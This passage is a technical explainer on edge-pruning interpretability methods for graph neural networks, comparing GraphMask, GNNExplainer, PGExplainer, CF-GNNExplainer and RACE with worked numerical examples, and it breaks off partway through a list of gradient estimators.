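# Pruning edges in graph neural networks to find which relations a prediction depends on

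## Graph neural networks and the question of which edges matter

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and connections between pairs of them, called edges. The network keeps a vector for each node, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Researchers in natural language processing use them to give a model grammatical or factual structure that is only implicit in plain text.

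A trained GNN's output does not show which connections the prediction depended on. Edge pruning is one way to find out. The analyst removes connections from the computation, checks whether the output stays the same, and treats the connections that can't be removed without changing it as evidence of what the network used. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced GraphMask, a method of this kind for networks that process language.

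### Words, mentions and relation types

A dependency tree represents a sentence's grammar as a graph. Each word is a node, and an edge runs from each head word to the words that depend on it. In "Sequa makes engines", shortened from an example in Marcheggiani and Titov (2017), *Encoding Sentences with Graph Convolutional Networks for Semantic Role Labeling*, the head is "makes", with edges to "Sequa" and "engines". Each edge is labeled with its relation type, which is subject for "Sequa" and object for "engines".

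Marcheggiani and Titov built a network for semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom. They saw no reason for information to flow only from heads to dependents, so they turned every syntactic link into two edges, one in each direction, with different labels. They also gave every word a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its old vector feeds into its new one.

Relation types allow a network to treat a subject differently from an object. The obvious way to do this is to give each type its own weight matrix, but that requires many parameters. One model trained on English data with 48 syntactic functions would have needed 97 matrices in every layer, 48 for each direction and one for self-loops. It instead used three matrices, one for each direction and one for self-loops, and the specific label affected only an added constant.

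Other graphs have links between sentences, which syntactic links cannot provide. If the next sentence is "The company also repairs them," a co-reference link joins "The company" to "Sequa" because both are mentions of the same firm. In a question-answering network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed, the nodes are mentions like these rather than words, and co-reference is one of four relation types.

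### Message passing, worked by hand

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models followed one scheme, which they called message passing. Neighbours send messages, each node updates its state from the sum of what arrives, and a readout function turns the final states into a prediction. Almost every GNN in use still fits that description, according to a survey by Bahi (2026), *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. Schlichtkrull and colleagues define a layer by two equations, with the update folded into the aggregation. In a slightly lighter notation they are:

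$$m_k(u \to v) = M_k\big(x_{k-1}(u),\; x_{k-1}(v),\; r(u,v)\big)$$

$$x_k(v) = A_k\big(\{\, m_k(u \to v) : u \in N(v) \,\}\big)$$

The subscript $k$ numbers the layer, $x_{k-1}(u)$ is the vector of node $u$ after $k-1$ layers, $r(u,v)$ is the relation type of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The message function $M$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$, and the aggregation function $A$ combines the messages arriving at $v$ into its new vector. Because neighbours have no particular order, $A$ must give the same result for any ordering, which is why most networks use a sum, a mean or a maximum.

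Suppose each vector in the three-word sentence is a single number, starting at 1 for "Sequa", 2 for "makes" and 4 for "engines". A head sends its number unchanged to a dependent, a dependent sends double its number to its head, and a self-loop returns a node's number unchanged. Aggregation sums the messages each node receives. In the first layer, "makes" receives 2 from itself, 2 from "Sequa" and 8 from "engines", so its new value is 12. "Sequa" receives 1 from itself and 2 from "makes".

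| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequa | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| makes | 2 | 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 | 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 |
| engines | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 12 = 18 |

The aggregation function already affects which messages matter. If the layer had taken a maximum, "makes" would have become 8 in the first layer, and the messages from "Sequa" and from "makes" itself would have had no effect. Bahi notes that a maximum discards all but the dominant neighbour, while a mean discards the number of neighbours.

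If the starting value of "engines" changes from 4 to 5, the value of "Sequa" is still 3 after one layer, because the two words share no edge. After two layers it is 17 instead of 15, because "engines" changed the value of "makes" in the first layer and "makes" changed the value of "Sequa" in the second. In general, a network with $K$ layers carries information across at most $K$ edges.

It follows that an edge can matter at one layer and be idle at another. Suppose the prediction depends only on the final value of "Sequa". There are four edges between words and two layers, so eight messages (leaving self-loops aside). Setting each of them to zero in turn gives these final values for "Sequa", against 15 for the full computation:

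| Blocked message | Blocked in layer 1 | Blocked in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| makes → Sequa | 13 | 3 |
| Sequa → makes | 13 | 15 |
| engines → makes | 7 | 15 |
| makes → engines | 15 | 15 |

The edge from "engines" to "makes" accounts for more than half of the result in the first layer and none of it in the second. A list of important edges that left out the layers would not show this difference.

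In a network this small, the wiring alone determines which messages go unused, because a message that reaches "makes" in the last layer has no further layer in which to reach "Sequa". The messages worth investigating are those that the wiring allows to affect the prediction, because the graph doesn't show whether the trained model uses them.

### Explaining a model that is already trained

A post-hoc explanation identifies which edges, at which layer, a trained model needed for a particular prediction, without changing the model's weights. An experiment on word vectors shows why that explanation may not hold if the model is retrained. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained classifiers on several linguistic tasks with 50-dimensional word vectors, then set one dimension at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability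 of the correct label. With one widely used set of vectors, GloVe, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, a different dimension became dominant. When they deleted both and retrained, performance did not drop.

The original classifiers had relied heavily on a dimension that the tasks did not require. A researcher who retrains a model without part of its input therefore learns about the task, or about what other models could do. To learn what a particular model depends on, the researcher has to intervene on that model. The same applies to edges. A network retrained without co-reference links may do just as well by other means, but that would not show whether the original network used those links.

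### Why attention weights and gates do not settle it

Some GNNs already attach a number to every edge. A graph attention network computes a weight for each incoming edge and takes a weighted average of the messages. Marcheggiani and Titov multiply each message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, partly so that edges an automatic parser got wrong count for less. These numbers could be read as importance scores, which would require no extra computation.

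A small gate does not necessarily block a message, because the sigmoid that produces the gates never returns exactly 0. If every gate in a layer equals 0.1, multiplying the next layer's weights by ten gives the same output as leaving every gate fully open, so the gates have rescaled the messages without filtering any out. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the gates in their reimplementation of Marcheggiani and Titov's network mostly scaled messages in this way, and that dropping the messages with the lowest gates badly damaged the network's predictions.

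Attention weights have a related problem, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) described in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An attention layer adds up vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so the size of a contribution depends on the vector's length as well as its weight. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, while a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.8. In BERT, a widely studied transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator tokens between passages drew large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). Graph attention layers also sum weighted vectors, so contributions in them depend on vector length too, though the BERT measurements do not apply to them.

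Attention weights are harder to interpret when a network has several layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that researchers who use graph attention as an explanation mostly average each edge's weight over the layers. In their example, a two-layer network gives one edge a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575. But whatever the edge carries in the first layer then passes through a self-loop with weight 0.25 before it reaches the output, so that route contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Adding the second layer's 0.25 gives 0.475, and less than half of that comes from the first layer.

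Shin and colleagues conclude that attention networks are highly explainable once one multiplies the weights along each path and sums over paths. Their corrected scores beat plain averaging in their tests of faithfulness and accuracy. However, the scores are still computed only from attention weights, so they leave out vector length. They also only rank the edges, and a low-ranked edge may still affect the prediction.

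### Erasure search

Deleting a message and rerunning the network guarantees that information found only in that message did not influence the new output. Li and colleagues applied this idea to text, and also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision. Erasure search on edges instead looks for the largest set that can be removed without changing the prediction.

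Edge pruning has a precise objective, unlike many importance scores. It also gives a yes or no for each edge, so chains of surviving edges can be read as paths without comparing fractional scores. Because the result depends only on the model's output, two different decoders that compute the same function on top of a GNN yield the same answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network, lacks this property.

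In the "Sequa" example, a search that requires an output of exactly 15 can remove four of the eight messages, the ones whose removal left 15 in the table above. It has only $2^8 = 256$ subsets to check. But $n$ edges have $2^n$ subsets, and each one requires a new run of the network. Thirty edges have more than a billion subsets, which would take about twelve days to check for one prediction at a thousand runs per second. Deciding separately for each of $L$ layers raises the count to $2^{nL}$. The question-answering graphs that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied have thousands of edges per example, so exhaustive search is infeasible.

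The usual shortcut, used in the table, is to remove one feature at a time, which takes only one extra run per feature. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, warn that this can underestimate contributions because of saturation. Suppose a model takes the maximum of the values sent by two neighbours, and both send 8. Removing either neighbour leaves the maximum at 8, so both score zero, although removing both would change the result.

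One-at-a-time removal can also count the same influence twice. Blocking "engines → makes" in layer 1 lowers "Sequa" by 8 points and blocking "makes → Sequa" in layer 2 lowers it by 12, but blocking both lowers it by 12 rather than 20, because the two edges lie on the same path. Edges in a multi-layer network are strongly dependent on one another. De Cao and colleagues add that even removing edges one at a time takes a lot of computation for large modern models.

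Besides being slow, the search can misidentify which messages the network used, an error called hindsight bias. If the prediction in the example were only whether the value is above 10, the search could discard six messages and keep two, even though the network had added up four.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Hindsight bias makes explanations less faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but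 unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

With linguistic graphs, readers can easily mistake a plausible explanation for one that shows what the network used, because they understand what the edges mean. An explanation of the role of "Sequa" that highlights its subject link to "makes" looks right to anyone who knows grammar, even if the network ignored the link and used word order.

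Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They extend this argument to labels that people supply in advance, which record what a model should rely on. De Cao and colleagues add that one purpose of explaining a model is to find its defects, which are usually cases where it does not behave as a person would. A method that scores well by agreeing with people may therefore be poor at finding them.

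Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

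The remaining tests are on the model itself, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass them all. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will find inputs on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

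## GNNExplainer and other learned edge masks

Erasure search is slow because it treats each edge as either in or out. A learned mask instead gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales its message. The output changes smoothly with these numbers, so gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to graphs and presented the method as the first general way to explain a GNN's predictions.

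### Fitting a mask to one prediction

GNNExplainer starts from a trained network and a single prediction, such as the class of one node. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ among the edges that can carry information to that node. Ying and colleagues define the best subgraph as the one that has the most mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

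Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The term $H(Y)$ is constant because the network's weights do not change, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the network's prediction is least uncertain. A cap on the size of $G_S$ stops the search from returning the whole graph.

To make this computable, Ying and colleagues treat each edge as present with its own independent probability. They then run the network once on the average graph, where each edge is weighted by its probability, rather than many times on random subgraphs. Jensen's inequality would justify this shortcut if the network were a convex function, but neural networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues defend the shortcut by reporting that it often led to good explanations in their experiments.

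They also replace the entropy with a loss on the predicted class. Entropy only measures how concentrated the output is, so a subgraph that made the network confident of a different class would have scored well too. With penalties added, the practical objective is, in outline:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\hat y \mid A \odot g) + \lambda_1 \sum_e g_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e h(g_e), \qquad g_e = \sigma(M_e)$$

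The matrix $A$ records which edges exist, $\hat y$ is the original prediction, and $g_e$ is the mask value of edge $e$. Each mask value is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of a trainable number $M_e$. The first term rewards masks that preserve the prediction, the second penalises large masks, and $h(g) = -g\ln g - (1-g)\ln(1-g)$ penalises mask values between 0 and 1.

The size penalty pushes an edge's mask value down at the same rate whatever the value is. Ying and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\lambda_1$, to 0.005, so lowering a mask value from 0.5 to 0 reduces the penalty by 0.0025. This offsets the increase in prediction loss when the predicted class's probability falls from 0.900 to about 0.898. If removing the edge would lower the probability further, keeping it gives a lower total loss.

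The entropy penalty is highest at a mask value of 0.5, where $h$ is 0.693, compared with 0.325 at 0.1 or 0.9. Its slope at 0.5 is zero, so it doesn't move a value that is exactly there. Once another term in the loss moves the value to 0.4, the entropy penalty pushes it further down, and at 0.6 it pushes it up. A small early difference can therefore determine whether an edge is kept, and because the masks start from random values, separate runs can keep different edges.

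### What a soft mask lets through

Like Marcheggiani and Titov's gates, a sigmoid mask never closes an edge completely. In the "Sequa" example, with a mask value of 0.1, the first-layer message from "engines" to "makes" is 0.8 instead of 8. If the rest of the network depends only on whether the message is positive, 0.8 has the same effect as 8. Ten such edges, each masked at 0.1, would together deliver 8, as much as one fully open edge.

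A soft mask can also add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain, because it allows values other than 0 and 1. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the "introduced evidence" problem. The network trained on whole edges, so it may not treat an edge with a mask value of 0.3 as a weaker version of the same edge.

To get a subgraph from the mask, Ying and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value that keeps a chosen number of edges, then take the connected component that contains the explained node. However, they optimise the mask on the soft graph and don't run the network again on the thresholded one. If ten edges with weights of 0.1 together supported the prediction, a threshold of 0.5 would remove all of them.

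GNNExplainer also gives each edge a single value for all layers, so its masks cannot show at which layer an edge mattered.

### PGExplainer's shared predictor

Explaining a thousand predictions with GNNExplainer means fitting a thousand masks. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network to predict the masks for all of them. Training one function over many examples in this way is known as amortisation. To explain the class of node $v$, the predictor takes the final vectors of the edge's two ends and of $v$ itself, and returns a score for the edge:

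$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

When the prediction concerns a whole graph, the predictor leaves out $z_v$. During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random mask value close to 0 or 1:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln \epsilon - \ln(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ pushes the mask values closer to 0 or 1. For an edge with a score of 1 and a random draw $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the mask value is 0.40 at temperature 1 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1. With a draw of 0.5, the values are 0.73 and 0.99995. The randomness comes from $\epsilon$ alone, so gradients can flow back to the score. These samples leak much less than GNNExplainer's soft values, although they never equal 0.

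The trained GNN runs on the sampled graph, and the loss compares its output with the original prediction. Like GNNExplainer, Luo and colleagues add size and entropy penalties and use the same mask in every layer.

Explaining a new graph takes only a pass through the trained predictor. Luo and colleagues measured explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer's, excluding the time to train the predictor. Sharing weights across many examples also limits hindsight bias somewhat, because the weights can't be fitted to whichever edges happen to suffice for one example. But the predictor's inputs are the GNN's final vectors, which already contain the information behind the prediction, so the edges it selects can still depend on the outcome.

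### The planted-motif tests

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs they had built to have known correct explanations. One of these, BA-Shapes, starts from a random graph of 300 nodes, built by the Barabási–Albert procedure, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. They attached 80 "houses" to it, each with five nodes and six edges, and then added random edges as noise. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. They defined the correct explanation for a node in a house as the edges of that house.

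The usual score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher mask value than a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing gives 0.5. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists these values for the four node-classification sets that Ying and colleagues built:

| Dataset | Planted motif | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | five-node house | 0.925 | 0.963 |
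| BA-Community | house, in two joined BA-Shapes graphs | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | six-node cycle on a binary tree | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 3-by-3 grid on a binary tree | 0.875 | 0.907 |

Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat gradient and attention scores by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Luo and colleagues reported improving on GNNExplainer by up to 13.0% on node classification and up to 24.7% on graph classification.

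Later studies found weaker results. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports scores of 0.540 for GNNExplainer and 0.574 for PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles over ten random seeds. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2023), Agarwal, Queen and colleagues built a generator of graphs with planted explanations and measured how much each method's top edges overlapped with the planted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. GNNExplainer scored 0.152 and PGExplainer 0.117, while random edges scored 0.135.

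Another problem with the test is that a planted motif, like other labels people supply in advance, records what a network should rely on, not necessarily what it does. A network could recognise the top of a house from the three edges of the roof and ignore the floor. An explanation that named only the roof would then be faithful but still lose points. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection, and add that on some older datasets trivial baselines, such as a random edge, can recover the planted answer.

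Researchers disagree about what counts as a correct explanation on real data. MUTAG is a collection of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues counted carbon rings as a mistake because the rings are common in both classes of molecule, but neither group based its judgement on evidence of what the trained network used.

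### Keeping a prediction or flipping it

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a few edges that preserve the prediction, while counterfactual methods look for the fewest changes that flip it. In the version of the "Sequa" example where the prediction is only whether the final value is above 10, the message from "engines" to "makes" in the first layer and the message from "makes" to "Sequa" in the second are together enough to preserve the prediction. Blocking either one would flip it, so a counterfactual explanation needs only one message, and it can be either one. The counterfactual explanation can be the larger one when messages are redundant. For example, if a node takes the maximum of two equal messages, keeping one edge is enough to preserve the result, but both must be removed to change it.

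*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) learns a mask for counterfactual explanations, looking for a small set of edges whose deletion changes the prediction. One term of its loss pushes the network away from its original prediction until the prediction flips, and another counts deleted edges. At every step, the method rounds the mask to zeros and ones and runs the network on the resulting graph, so each edge is either fully present or deleted when a flip is observed. Gradients update the soft values underneath. The method returns the smallest deletion that flipped the prediction during the search.

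On Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 79%, 93% and 61% of predictions, deleting an average of 1.5 to 2.4 edges. For nodes in motifs, at least 94% of the explanations deleted only motif edges. When Lucic and colleagues instead deleted the top six edges selected by GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, 82% of predictions stayed the same. They note that this is unsurprising because GNNExplainer wasn't designed to find deletions that flip a prediction. But it means that the "important edges" from the two kinds of method are not interchangeable.

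Some newer methods add edges as well as deleting them. *ATEX-CF* (2026) does both, but notes that deletion still dominates counterfactual work. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that additions can also offer useful insights. Added edges can show how to change a prediction, but the network did not use them to make the original one.

### RACE and relation types

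A list of deleted edges does not directly answer a question such as whether a prediction depended on citations or on shared authors. Yao and Zhao (2026), in *RACE*, a preprint from September, address this for graphs with several relation types. They train a network with separate weights for each type, freeze it, and learn one mask per relation type, with a value $m_e$ for every edge of that type. The loss has three terms:

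$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_v\big[\max(0,\, M_v + \kappa)\big]}_{\text{flip}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{E}\sum_e (1 - m_e)}_{\text{few deletions}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{E}\sum_e m_e(1 - m_e)}_{\text{near 0 or 1}}$$

$M_v$ is the margin, the probability of the originally predicted class minus that of the most probable other class, and $E$ is the number of edges. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.3, and minimising the flip term reduces it. If deletions change them to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin is −0.1. With $\kappa = 0$, as in the main experiments, the flip term is then zero, so the optimisation can focus on nodes whose predictions have not flipped yet.

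RACE's second term penalizes each deleted edge, so it pushes a mask value of 0.5 towards 1, whereas GNNExplainer's size penalty pushes it towards 0 by penalizing each edge kept. RACE's third term serves the same purpose as the entropy penalty. It peaks at 0.25 when the mask value is 0.5, and its slope there is zero.

Yao and Zhao use the soft mask to rank edges, not as the explanation itself. They delete the edges in batches and, after each batch, run the network on a graph where every edge is either fully present or removed. They then restore edges whose deletion was not needed to flip the prediction. Every flip they report has therefore been measured on the discrete model.

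The full method adds a search over relation types. For each node, it tries every combination of types and selects the smallest one that flips the prediction when all its edges are removed. With two types, as in the main datasets, there are only four combinations. If none works, the method reports that. If one does, it restores the deleted edges one at a time until restoring any remaining edge would undo the flip. On ACM, a network of academic papers, this cut the average deletion from 57% of the edges around a node to about 11%.

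The final set is not always the smallest possible. In 120 cases small enough for exhaustive search, the restoration procedure matched the minimum in 102, and in 5 it deleted one edge too many. In larger cases, the procedure sometimes reached its limit on network runs. The flip was still verified, but some of the deleted edges may have been unnecessary.

Yao and Zhao's main comparison covers three datasets, with ten random seeds each. The strongest baseline is CF², an earlier method that combines the keeping and flipping objectives.

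| Dataset | Nodes | Relation types | Flipped by CF² | Flipped by RACE | Flipped by removing whole types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 12,499 | shared author, shared keyword | 21.6% | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Cora-derived | 2,708 | citation, common neighbour | 45.8% | 48.4% | 33.7% |
| ogbn-mag sample | 30,000 | shared author, citation | 16.8% | 18.2% | 16.7% |

The gains are small, and RACE cannot flip fewer nodes than CF² because the ablation lists CF² as the fallback for nodes where no combination of relation types works. Yao and Zhao report a p-value of 0.002 for each gain before correcting for multiple tests and at most 0.062 afterwards, which does not establish significance at the 0.05 level. The learned masks contribute little to the gains. Without the relation search, they flipped 21.6%, 45.2% and 16.8% of nodes, about the same as CF-GNNExplainer's objective did on the same networks.

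The last column of the table may be the more informative result because it shows that, for most nodes, no removal of whole relation types changed the prediction. A method that always returns a relation would have missed this. When the prediction did change, removing one type was usually enough. On ACM, deleting shared-author links flipped about 15% of predictions, and deleting shared-keyword links flipped about 3%.

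The selected relation is not necessarily the one the network relied on. Yao and Zhao tested this on synthetic graphs with a known relation generating the labels. The exact search recovered that relation at a rate of 0.529 with three relation types, 0.292 with five and 0.151 with ten. When deleting either the real cause or a noise relation would flip the prediction, the search selects whichever requires removing fewer edges. A simpler greedy search, which ranks relations by their effect, did better, at 0.634, 0.440 and 0.286. These rates are too low to support the abstract's claim that the search recovers the relation the model relies on.

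The table below compares these designs with GraphMask, which learns a separate mask for each layer. GraphMask penalizes the number of nonzero gates (an L0 penalty) and samples its gates from a hard concrete distribution, which can return exactly 0 or 1.

| Method | Fitted to | Mask per layer | Mask values | Penalty | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | one prediction | no | soft, with a threshold at the end | size and entropy | Which few edges keep the prediction? |
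| PGExplainer | many predictions, through a shared predictor | no | nearly binary samples | size and entropy | Which few edges keep the prediction? |
| CF-GNNExplainer | one prediction | no | rounded to 0 or 1 at every step | number of deletions | Which fewest deletions flip it? |
| RACE | all explained nodes together, with a relation search for each | no | soft, then whole deletions checked on the model | deletions and $m(1-m)$ | Which relation types, and which of their edges, flip it? |
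| GraphMask | many predictions, through a shared predictor | yes | can be exactly 0 or 1 | L0 | Which messages can go without changing the prediction? |

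## How GraphMask learns which edges each layer can drop

GraphMask trains a small classifier to predict, for every edge at every layer, whether a constant could replace the message on that edge without changing the network's output. Training adjusts the classifier's weights and one constant vector per layer, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the learned baseline. The weights of the network under study stay frozen.

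### Running the network twice

To explain a prediction, GraphMask first runs the original network on the full graph and stores every node vector and every message. For each edge at each layer, it joins three vectors end to end: the source node's vector, the target node's vector and the message between them. The classifier, a network with one hidden layer, turns the result into a single number called a location:

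$$q_k(u \to v) = \big[\,x_{k-1}(u);\; x_{k-1}(v);\; m_k(u \to v)\,\big]$$

$$\gamma_k(u \to v) = W_2^{(k)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(W_1^{(k)} q_k(u \to v))\big)$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each layer has its own pair of matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, so the classifier can apply different criteria at different depths. The higher the location, the more likely the gate $z_k(u \to v)$ is to be open. The gate then determines what the target node receives:

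$$\tilde m_k(u \to v) = z_k(u \to v)\, m_k(u \to v) + \big(1 - z_k(u \to v)\big)\, b_k$$

With a gate of 1, the message passes unchanged. With a gate of 0, the node receives the baseline $b_k$ instead.

GraphMask runs the network a second time with these gates in place. From the second layer on, the network computes its messages from the altered node vectors, so blocking an early message also affects the later layers. In the "Sequa" example, the first-layer message from "engines" to "makes" is 8. If its gate is 0 and the baseline is 3, "makes" becomes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 instead of 12. It then sends 7 to "Sequa" in the second layer, and "Sequa" ends at 10 instead of 15. This message is not superfluous if the output needs to stay near 15.

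GraphMask computes the gates from the first run. The second-layer gate on "makes → Sequa" therefore depends on the original value of "makes", 12, which includes the 8 from "engines" even if the second run blocks it. In principle, the pattern of open gates could carry some information from a discarded message to the output. Schlichtkrull and colleagues claim that no edge outside the retained subgraphs influences the prediction, but this is strictly true only if we treat the gates as fixed.

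### Why blocked messages become a baseline

GraphMask avoids the simpler option of setting blocked messages to zero because GNNs can be very sensitive to changes in the graph. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few.

Suppose every node in the training data had about 100 neighbours, each sending a number near 0.5, so the messages to each node summed to about 50. Replacing 95 of those messages with zeros would leave a sum of about 2.5, which the later layers never encountered in training. The output could change drastically even if the 95 messages carried no information about the example, and a pruning method would then have to keep them. Replacing them with a baseline of 0.5 instead keeps the sum near 50, and the five remaining messages can still raise or lower it.

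Training sets the baseline to the constant that best preserves the outputs. Every edge in a layer shares that constant across all examples, so it can't replace content that varies. If "engines" starts at 4 in one sentence and 5 in another, its first-layer message to "makes" is 8 in the first and 10 in the second. A baseline of 8 reproduces the first sentence's output exactly but gives 15 instead of 17 for the second.

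In GraphMask, an edge is superfluous if the network doesn't need the particular content of its message. A blocked edge still delivers a replacement message, and the node's degree stays the same. An edge that always carries about the same message can therefore count as superfluous even if the network would fail with nothing in its place.

### Fewest open gates within a tolerance

GraphMask looks for the smallest number of open gates that keeps the output close to the original. For a graph $G$ with inputs $X$, let $f(G, X)$ be the original output and $f(G_S, X)$ the output of the gated run, where $G_S$ contains a separate subgraph for each layer. The problem is then:

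$$\min_{\pi,\, b}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_k(u \to v) \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G, X)\,\|\,f(G_S, X)\big] \le \beta$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the classifier's weights and $b$ for the baselines. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a nonzero gate and 0 otherwise, so the double sum counts open gates. $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\beta$ is the largest difference the analyst will accept. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow a difference because a network's output varies smoothly with its input, so they can't generally expect an exact match once anything changes. They used $\beta = 0.03$ for all their tasks.

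How strict the tolerance is depends on $D$, which has to suit the kind of output. For class probabilities, a natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original network gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, a tolerance of 0.03 allows the first to fall to about 0.81. If the original probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, swapping them changes the predicted class but produces a divergence of only 0.02, which is within the tolerance. An analyst therefore has to check that the gated run gives the same prediction before calling the blocked messages superfluous.

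Gradient descent does not handle a constraint directly, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues turn it into a price using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi,\, b}\; \sum_{(G, X)} \Big( \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_k(u \to v) \neq 0\big] + \lambda \big( D\big[f(G, X)\,\|\,f(G_S, X)\big] - \beta \big) \Big)$$

The outer sum runs over the training examples. Closing one gate lowers the objective by 1. If closing it also raises the divergence by 0.04, that adds $0.04\lambda$ to the objective. At $\lambda = 10$ the increase is 0.4, which is less than 1, so closing the gate is worthwhile. At $\lambda = 50$ the increase is 2, so the gate should stay open.

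Training updates $\lambda$ by gradient ascent on the objective, and the classifier and baselines by gradient descent. The gradient with respect to $\lambda$ is the divergence minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, a divergence of 0.08 gives a gradient of 0.05, so $\lambda$ rises until the classifier reopens enough gates to bring the divergence back to 0.03. A divergence of 0.01 gives a gradient of −0.02, so $\lambda$ falls and the objective penalizes divergence less, which lets the classifier prune more edges. $\lambda$ can't go below zero, because a negative value would reward a larger divergence.

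GNNExplainer fixes the weight of its size penalty in advance, without setting a limit on the damage to the prediction. With GraphMask, the user sets a tolerance for that damage, and training finds the weight. Because a single multiplier covers all the training examples, the objective limits only their average divergence, so some examples can exceed the tolerance if others stay well below it. Gradient training is also not guaranteed to reach the true minimum, so the retained set of edges is not necessarily the smallest one that works.

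### Making the count of open gates trainable

An L0 penalty like this one counts the nonzero gates, which gives it no useful gradient. Lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged, so the slope there is zero and the penalty doesn't push the gate any closer to 0. The count changes only when a gate reaches exactly 0, where it jumps and has no slope. A gate that can only be 0 or 1 causes the same problem, because the step function that produces it is also flat almost everywhere.

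The usual way around this is to make each gate random and minimise the expected number of open gates. An open probability can change gradually even when the gate itself can't. The remaining difficulty is getting a gradient for the effect of random gates on the output. Schlichtkrull and colleagues considered three options:

- A score-function estimator called REINFORCE samples gates and makes the combinations that did well more likely. Its gradient estimates are very noisy.
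- A straight-through estimator uses hard gates to compute the output but ignores the step when it computes gradients. This makes the gradients biased.
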